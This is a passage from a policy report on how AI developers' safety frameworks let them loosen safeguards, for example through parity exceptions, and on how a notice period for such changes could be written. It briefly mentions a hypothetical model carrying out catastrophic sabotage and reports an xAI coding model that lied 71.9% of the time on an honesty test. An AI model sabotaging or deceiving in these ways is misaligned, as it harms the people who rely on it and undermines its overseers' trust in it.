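Agencies often use the good-cause exception. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them, citing good cause in most cases. An earlier GAO count found that about half of final rules published in 1997 had skipped the proposal stage, so the figures do not show steady growth, and many of the rules were routine. Comparable recent counts are hard to find. But in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the exception when repealing regulations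 they considered unlawful, which extends it to large-scale loosening.

A case from 2012 resembles a developer loosening a safeguard just before a launch. Navistar, a truck maker, had chosen an engine technology that did not meet a federal pollution limit, and it was running out of the credits that let it keep selling its engines. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule, without asking for comments, that let Navistar pay a penalty on each engine instead. Competitors that had spent money to meet the limit sued. A federal appeals court struck down the rule because rescuing one company from the results of its own choices was not an emergency that justified skipping comments. By then, the rule had been in force for more than four months.

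The WARN Act, which requires employers to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff, has a similar exception. Employers can give less notice if the cause was not reasonably foreseeable 60 days ahead. An employer judges this for itself, but it must still give as much notice as it can, explain why the notice is short, and prove its case if workers sue. In 2017 a federal appeals court excused Eclipse Aviation, a jet maker that had laid off its staff after a rescue sale fell through, because the sale's failure had not been probable beforehand.

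Nobody seems to count how often employers rely on this exception. Its use presumably jumped in the pandemic year of 2020, when few notices came 60 days ahead, and fell afterwards.

A competitor's launch would probably not count as unforeseeable under the WARN Act. AI companies release models every few weeks, so a developer can foresee that some rival will soon match its latest model, even if it cannot predict the day.

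### OpenAI's parity exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed parity exception. If another developer produces or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area of capability. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

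OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also promises to share information that supports its claim to have the more protective safeguards.

The clause drew criticism immediately. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that the race to the bottom was speeding up, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. Both critics were responding to a one-sentence version of the clause that left out the conditions. The requirement to stay above the rival is a real restriction, and it is meant to prevent exactly such a race.

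However, OpenAI itself checks whether all the conditions are met, and the clause sets no date for the public acknowledgement. Because the framework's text already permits the lower safeguard, using the clause would not trigger a notice period that applied only to changes in the text, and it would probably not breach California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the exception. When its safety advisory group assesses the safeguards for any launch, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards at OpenAI look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered them.

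There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the exception, but it matters more now than in 2025 because OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical in September 2026. The company had begun rewriting the framework that August, and it is unclear whether the exception will remain.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's exception has widened. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, which allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version allowed one whenever a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would also press the US government to act.

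Version 3 turned the arrangement round. Anthropic had previously started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from more modest safeguards and promises to raise them in certain situations. Anthropic listed three in the July 2026 version:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
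- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises apply only to models that could replace top research teams or dramatically accelerate their work. The second also applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic does not have to announce an exception when that happens, because the promise never applies.

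Under version 3, if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent safeguard. The trust has no vote on changes to the policy itself, so it has more power over a single decision of this kind than over a permanent loosening.

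Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. In it, the company said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The company listed no conditions and did not promise an announcement.

Meta's framework from the same month could produce the same result without an explicit parity exception. It reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If another company had already released a model with the same ability, Meta's would not be unique, so that response would not apply.

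If a developer compares its model with what was available on a fixed date, it cannot deny that the model is dangerous merely because another dangerous model exists. OpenAI compares the help a model gives people in making biological weapons with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds. A rival's launch in 2026 does not change either baseline, though the developer can still argue that its safeguards need not be as strong after the launch.

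### How two companies can talk each other down

Suppose two companies, Arden and Birch, each promise safeguards worth 100 points on a common scale. Each is allowed to lower its safeguards to match the other's if the other releases a similar model with weaker ones. Neither wants to start a race. But companies keep some security measures secret, so each gives the other credit for only 80% of its real safeguards.

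Arden launches first, with the full 100 points. Birch sees only 80 of those points, concludes that Arden has cut corners, and launches with 80. Arden then sees only 64 of Birch's 80. The table shows five launches, first under a simple right to match and then under a rule like OpenAI's, which requires the company to stay above its rival. In this example, the required margin is 10% of the points the company can see.

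| Launch | Company | Right to match | Must stay 10% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Birch | 80 | 88 |
| 3 | Arden | 64 | 77 |
| 4 | Birch | 51 | 68 |
| 5 | Arden | 41 | 60 |

Requiring each company to stay above its rival slows the fall in safeguards but does not stop it unless the margin is large enough. If each company misses a share *d* of the other's safeguards and adds a margin *m*, every launch multiplies the previous level by (1 − *d*)(1 + *m*). With *d* at 0.2, the margin must be at least 0.25 to keep safeguards from falling. Real safeguards do not fit on a single scale, and companies would not lower them at every launch, but it is realistic to assume that companies would underestimate each other's safeguards.

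OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would help by reducing *d*. Its requirement that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk is less reliable, because a company can compare each cut with the situation just before it. A drop from 100 to 88 may look acceptable, and so may one from 88 to 77, although the companies might never have accepted a drop from 100 to 60. Companies should compare each cut with the original promise.

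Delay is unusually useful here. If Birch had to announce its cut 60 days ahead and name Arden's launch as the reason, Arden could show that its safeguards were worth 100, and Birch would lose its stated reason for the cut. If Birch can lower its safeguards first and explain later, Arden may make a cut of its own before Birch explains.

Promises to go up together have a different weakness. If Arden and Birch each promise to adopt 100 points only after seeing strong evidence that the other has done so, both can stay at 60 forever without breaking their promises. Someone has to move first, and Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead would require it to, but only while the lead lasts.

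### Does restraint hand the lead to careless rivals?

Developers defend these exceptions by arguing that one company's restraint can make the world less safe. Anthropic fears falling behind careless rivals partly because responsible companies would then lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI adds that its own safeguards can prevent less of the total harm once a rival has released a dangerous model.

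OpenAI's point is strongest for misuse. An attacker who can already get everything they need from Birch's unguarded model gains little if Arden removes its filters too. But this assumes that Arden's model is no better at the task, no cheaper and no easier to obtain. OpenAI's point also fails for harm caused by the model itself, because Birch's carelessness doesn't make Arden's model any safer. If each company's model has an independent 2% chance of carrying out catastrophic sabotage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

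The argument that a developer would lose its lead depends on how long the restraint lasts. Suppose a rival launches a model on 1 March, and that day a developer gives 60 days' notice that it will loosen its safeguards to match the rival's. If the developer's own model is ready on 1 April, it can launch then under its existing safeguards and drop them on 30 April. The delay keeps those safeguards in place for 29 days after the launch but doesn't postpone it. The developer loses time only if it cannot meet the safeguards it promised. That may happen at the highest security levels, but a developer that finds a promise impossible can usually publish a loosening long before a rival's launch.

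Recent cases also suggest that companies can survive a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic's shares rose in November when it delayed a model by six weeks. However, OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A pause of several weeks is also limited evidence of how a company would fare during a year-long one, which is closer to what Anthropic fears.

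Companies copy one another's caution and excuses. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3 of Anthropic's policy to justify weaker commitments without adopting its new transparency measures. They also point out that the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

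If the difficulty is collective, a shared rule should address it better than a private exception. OpenAI now partly agrees. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin notes that the proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no consequence for breaking the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every leading developer to agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already called for governments to help with monitoring and coordination.

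A delay required by law would remove some of the need for parity exceptions, because competitors under the same law would also have to wait. It would not bind foreign developers, so companies could still argue for exceptions to keep up with them.

### Four ways to narrow an exception

An outside body could decide whether the claims behind an exception are true. For a parity exception, it would have to establish that the rival's model exists, has the dangerous capability and lacks a comparable safeguard. A government testing institute could check the filters on a public model within days. Assessing how well a rival protects its model's weights would be much harder, but the rival might show an official evidence it would never show a competitor. The outside body would not have to decide whether lowering the safeguard was wise, which should make its work faster and less political.

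Immediate publication is cheaper and needs no new institution. It lets the rival correct mistakes and lets customers see which safeguards apply. But if publication is the only requirement, a company can use the exception to make the same-day change that a delay rule is meant to prevent.

Automatic expiry limits how long a bad decision can last if somebody new decides whether to renew it. A national emergency declared by an American president lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have routinely renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Finland also extended its border law past the first expiry date, but the law's supporters had to win a five-sixths majority again.

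Expiry also works only if the decision made under the exception can be reversed. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore the filters when the exception ends. If it has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, restoring the safeguard does little.

Later ratification can be the strongest of these limits. In the 1930s the Swiss parliament often declared laws urgent to keep them away from referendums. In 1949 voters narrowly approved a constitutional change to stop this. Urgent laws still take effect at once but must have an end date. If opponents collect enough signatures for a referendum, the law lapses after a year unless voters approve it, and parliament cannot renew a rejected law by the urgent procedure. Opponents forced three votes on Switzerland's Covid-19 law between 2021 and 2023, and voters approved it each time, with about 60% or slightly more in favour.

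Ratification works less well if the same people decide again. American agencies often invite comments on a rule they have already issued under the good cause exception. In GAO's sample of 123 major rules issued without a proposal, agencies asked for comments on 77 but never responded to the comments they received on 26 of them. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. An AI developer's board would similarly have little reason to revisit an exception that had already let the company launch, unless the safeguard returned automatically when the board did nothing.

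### Why tightening needs no exception

Most safety emergencies call for stronger safeguards, and a delay that covers only loosening does not hold those up. OpenAI's emergency measures of August 2026, for example, would have needed no exception. They included tighter network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A developer may also need to replace a safeguard quickly, for example because a monitoring tool has started leaking customers' data. The replacement is not a loosening if it is at least as strong as the original. Anthropic's policy already works this way for its protections against chemical and biological weapons, where the details may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust.

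Occasionally a developer might have a good reason to loosen a safeguard within days. During an outbreak, vaccine researchers might need answers that a biology filter blocks, and the first version of Anthropic's policy described a scenario in which AI was needed to defend against a reckless developer. But Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters, and exempting a few laboratories would usually meet the emergency without weakening the safeguard for everyone else.

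## How should a notice period for AI safety commitments be written?

A workable rule would require a developer to publish any loosening at least 45 days before using it, and would keep pending launches under the old text for longer than that. The protection for pending launches matters more than the exact number of days. The hardest part to draft is the definition of a loosening, because a developer could avoid the notice period by calling a change a clarification.

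### What counts as a loosening, and who decides

A notice rule can treat a change as a loosening if it lets the developer do something the old text forbade, so nobody has to judge whether the change is wise. Anthropic's 2025 footnote was a loosening because it narrowed the list of thieves the company had to guard against, although it changed no threshold. Its 2024 decision to replace a fixed sixfold testing margin with informal estimates was also a loosening. Longer gaps between tests would count too, as would changing "we will" to "we will strive to".

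The rule also has to list the documents it covers. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, complains that the compliance framework is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. If a notice rule covered only the compliance framework, Anthropic could drop most of its detailed promises without warning.

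Some promises appear in neither document. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Applying a notice period to every essay would probably make executives write fewer of them. It seems better for the notice period to cover the framework, any legal version of it and any other document that sets current safeguards, and to leave out essays until the developer formally adopts their promises.

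Letting developers classify their own changes takes little effort but is easy to abuse. It would be better for an independent person inside the company to classify them, but few companies seem to have one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, but its risk officer also proposes changes to the policy. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

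Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. A similar rule would be a better way to identify loosenings: a change could count as one if any director, trustee or outside reviewer said so. One cautious person could then impose a short delay but not block the change. At a developer without a trust, an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider with employee-like access, could have this power. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

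When a revision mixes weaker and stricter rules, the developer should apply the stricter ones at once and delay the weaker ones. If the developer claims that the parts cannot work separately, the whole revision should wait. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thought the new roadmap was incompatible with the old policy because staff needed to know which of two plans to follow. He saw less conflict between the old policy and the new risk reports, though he expected the old thresholds to distort them. So in February 2026 Anthropic could probably have started the risk reports immediately and delayed the roadmap along with the weaker rules.

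### How long the period should be

Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave customers slightly longer to adapt to new rules on what they may do with Claude. It was published on 8 October, and the rules took effect 35 days later, on 12 November. Customers may need that time to change their products, whereas a safety framework mainly binds Anthropic. Still, the update shows that the company can publish a finished policy five weeks before it takes effect.

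Neither period would have been quite long enough for version 3.0 of the safety policy. Mowshowitz published the second part of his critique 38 days after the policy came out, so a 45-day period would have left Anthropic only a week to consider it.

The drawback of a longer notice period is that models change more before it ends. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), tracks the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) in *d* days.

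The table compares this growth with the five versions of its policy that Anthropic issued between February and July 2026, 27 to 43 days apart. Four count as loosenings, on the cautious assumption that the revised weapons threshold in version 3.3 was one.

| Notice period | Growth in task length | Most versions pending at once, if every change waits | Most versions pending at once, if only loosenings wait |
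|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1 | 1 |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 2 | 1 |
| 45 days | 1.3 times | 2 | 2 |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 3 | 2 |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 3 | 2 |
| 120 days | 2.1 times | 4 | 3 |

If every change had needed 90 days' notice, readers would have faced three pending versions for most of the time between late April and late July, each amending a text that might not yet have been in force.

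The growth figures are fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which means time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 over 90 days. A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model's ability to help with biological weapons could grow at a different rate.

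Fast growth in model capabilities only partly supports short notice, because the old safeguards stay in place while models improve. But the developer's reasons for the change can become outdated during the notice period. A developer might argue on day 0 that its models are too weak to need a certain safeguard. By day 90 its newest model may handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and the argument may no longer hold. Somebody should therefore check the reasons again before the change takes effect, especially after a long wait.

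Forty-five days seems a reasonable compromise. Sixty would also be defensible, but 14 would end before most careful readers had finished.

### What to publish, and what restarts the clock

A notice needs marked-up text, but readers can easily overlook it. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had dropped an early commitment about its fourth safety level by the time it released Claude Opus 4. The web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the change. A marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it, but readers had to open the file and recognise which edits mattered.

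The developer should therefore publish a complete list of loosenings in plain words, with the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic does something similar on its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page, which keeps the original wording of former goals with their dates. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic completed it on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. A notice of loosening could use the same format, but it would have to appear before the change, whereas Anthropic adds goals to this page only after completing or changing them.

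Each item on the list also needs to give reasons, supporting evidence and the models it affects. If the models aren't listed, readers cannot tell a routine edit from a change that next month's launch depends on. A developer may have good reasons not to name an unreleased model or publish detailed test results. In that case, it could say publicly that the change affects one model in testing, and give the model's name and the detailed results to an outside reviewer.

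With a complete list, each loosening can have its own notice period, and if the developer leaves one off, only that one has to start again. The notice period should also restart if the developer changes a proposal to loosen the commitment further, much as the SEC treats certain changes to a trading plan as a new plan. It should not restart if the change makes the proposal stricter. Suppose the board in the earlier example wants one employee instead of two to approve any copying of a model's weights. On day 40, critics persuade it to keep two for the most capable models. The revised proposal can still take effect on day 45. If the board instead decides that nobody needs to approve a copy, the notice period restarts and runs until day 85. Allowing concessions without a restart avoids the result in Indiana, where a concession set an amendment's supporters back two years.

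### Which text governs a pending launch

Leading developers nearly always have a model in training or testing, so most changes that loosen a commitment will affect a pending launch. The simplest rule is to apply whichever version of the commitment is in force on each day. A stricter rule would hold the pending model to the old version until the developer had published the model's test results and a further full notice period had passed.

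Suppose a developer publishes a loosening on day 0, launches a model on day 30 and publishes the model's test results at launch.

| Notice period | With the hold: text at launch | With the hold: new text applies from | Without the hold: text at launch | Without the hold: new text applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Old | Day 44 | New | Day 14 |
| 45 days | Old | Day 75 | Old | Day 45 |
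| 90 days | Old | Day 120 | Old | Day 90 |

Without the hold, a 14-day rule has no effect on this launch. A 45-day rule keeps the old safeguard in place for only 15 days after release, and the developer could avoid even that by postponing the launch until day 45.

With the hold, the old text governs the launch under all three rules. A 14-day period with the hold keeps the old safeguard on the model until day 44, one day earlier than a 45-day period without the hold. Campaigners who had to bargain with a legislature could therefore accept a shorter period in return for the hold and lose little.

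The developer can shorten the hold by publishing its results early. Under the 45-day rule, if it publishes them with the proposal on day 0, both waiting periods end on day 45, and outsiders have all 45 days to compare the proposed change with the evidence.

A developer might try to avoid the hold by disputing which model it has launched. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

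The rule should therefore cover updates as well as new models. It could also presume that anything launched within 180 days of the notice was already pending, so that outsiders don't have to find out when training began. This would sometimes cover a model that the developer started after the notice, but the developer could still release it under the old text.

### Who answers objections, and what happens after a breach

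Objections are easy to ignore unless somebody has to answer them. The official who proposed the change can draft the replies, but the board should approve and publish them, because it can still abandon the change. The board could group similar objections and skip trivial ones, as American agencies do with public comments.

The work should be manageable. Karnofsky's essay answers a long series of questions about version 3.0, and he mentions getting many questions from people who saw private previews. He published his answers on the day the policy was released. If he had published them 45 days earlier, the public could have read them while Anthropic could still change the text.

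After answering, the board should vote again. As with British gambling limits, the change would lapse if the board didn't confirm it. A 30-day limit on confirmation would stop the board from keeping an old proposal in reserve, and the second vote would let directors check whether the original reasons still hold.

The best remedy for a breach of the notice period is to void the loosening, so that a developer that has already launched under the looser commitment must restore the old safeguard. Fines alone are a weak remedy. Gallagher compares California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

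Developers may ask for time to correct mistakes before they face a penalty. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that a law Anthropic proposed would have allowed 30 days. That is sensible if somebody forgot to attach a document. But if a developer launches under the weaker rule before the notice period ends, 30 days to correct the mistake could let it use that rule for two thirds of the time it should have waited. The developer should have to restore the old safeguard first and then start the notice period.

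If no law enforces the notice period, somebody still has to check that the company observes it. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer could easily compare the date each change was published with the date it took effect, though a breach might go unreported for most of a year.

### Ways round the rule

| Evasion | Counter |
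|---|---|
| Filing standing notices just in case | Each notice gives evidence and affected models, and lapses without a second vote |
| Bundling a loosening with a popular safeguard | The board votes on each loosening separately, and stricter rules start at once |
| Reinterpreting a promise without amending it | A new reading that permits more counts as a loosening |
| Making vague promises from the start | A law sets minimum content for frameworks |
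| Publishing just before a holiday | Days from 20 December to 5 January do not count |
| Launching before the deadline and dropping the safeguard soon afterwards | The hold keeps the old text in force after launch |

Some of these counters are stronger than others. A developer could still refile a standing notice every 75 days, for example, but each refiling would remind the public which safeguard the developer wanted to drop. Under the holiday rule, which is easy to apply, a developer that gave notice on 23 December 2026 would reach day 45 on 19 February instead of 6 February.

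Reinterpretation is harder to stop. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI had not changed the text, so a notice rule limited to amendments would not have applied.

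When a commitment's wording is unclear, the stricter reading should apply until the developer amends it. Courts often interpret insurance policies similarly, reading ambiguous terms against the insurer that wrote them. OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Under this rule, it would have had to apply the disputed safeguards or give notice that it wanted to remove them.

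A notice period is least useful for vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Such promises contain little to loosen. A legislature could require at least one specific safeguard for every capability threshold. It could also apply the notice period to safeguards that a developer already uses, but developers might then hesitate to try new ones.

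### The case against making promises harder to drop

Karnofsky makes the best case against such a rule. He has come to think that binding promises about AI are harder to get right than he expected, and that a mistaken one does damage every day it stays in force. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of its higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down on its own. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed those thresholds, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive, which a notice period would have kept in place for longer.

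Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic made it, so another 45 days would have lengthened the process by only about 12%. He wants "some friction" when Anthropic revises its policy, but less than this revision met. He also thinks a change at the last possible moment could send other developers a much worse signal than a principled revision.

His other point is harder to answer. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would react to later changes. That could have been a loss. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to certain jailbreaks because it got busy teams across the company to cooperate on one public goal. If a notice period discouraged developers from making promises like that, it could do more harm than the late changes it prevented.

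On the other hand, people had relied on the old policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that it was an explicit commitment and that the company should be held to it. Under a notice rule, such a promise would be definite and fairly modest, since the developer would only be promising to keep a safeguard until it had given 45 days' warning. If a developer is unwilling to promise that much, its policy already gave people little to rely on.

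The discouragement would probably increase with the length of the wait, which is another reason to prefer 45 days to 90. Developers could also keep ambitious goals outside the rule by labelling them as goals. Turning an existing promise into a goal would count as loosening. But a company writing its first framework could call everything a goal, and only a legal minimum would prevent that.

### An illustrative clause

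The following clause is this report's own illustration, and no developer or legislature has adopted it.

> **Notice of loosening.** A loosening is any amendment or interpretation that permits something the old text forbade. Any director, trustee or outside reviewer may classify a change as a loosening. Stricter rules take effect at once. The developer must publish each loosening at least 45 days before it takes effect, not counting 20 December to 5 January, with marked-up text, reasons, evidence and a list of affected models. Weakening a proposal, or omitting it from the notice, restarts its 45 days, but strengthening it does not. Pending launches, including any model or update released within 180 days of the notice, stay under the old text until 45 days after the developer publishes their test results. A loosening lapses unless the board publicly answers significant objections and confirms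 it within 30 days after the notice period. An exception may shorten these periods only if an outside body confirms the facts behind it. A loosening that breaches this clause has no effect, and the developer must restore the old safeguard immediately. This clause covers every document that sets current safeguards, and weakening this clause is a loosening.
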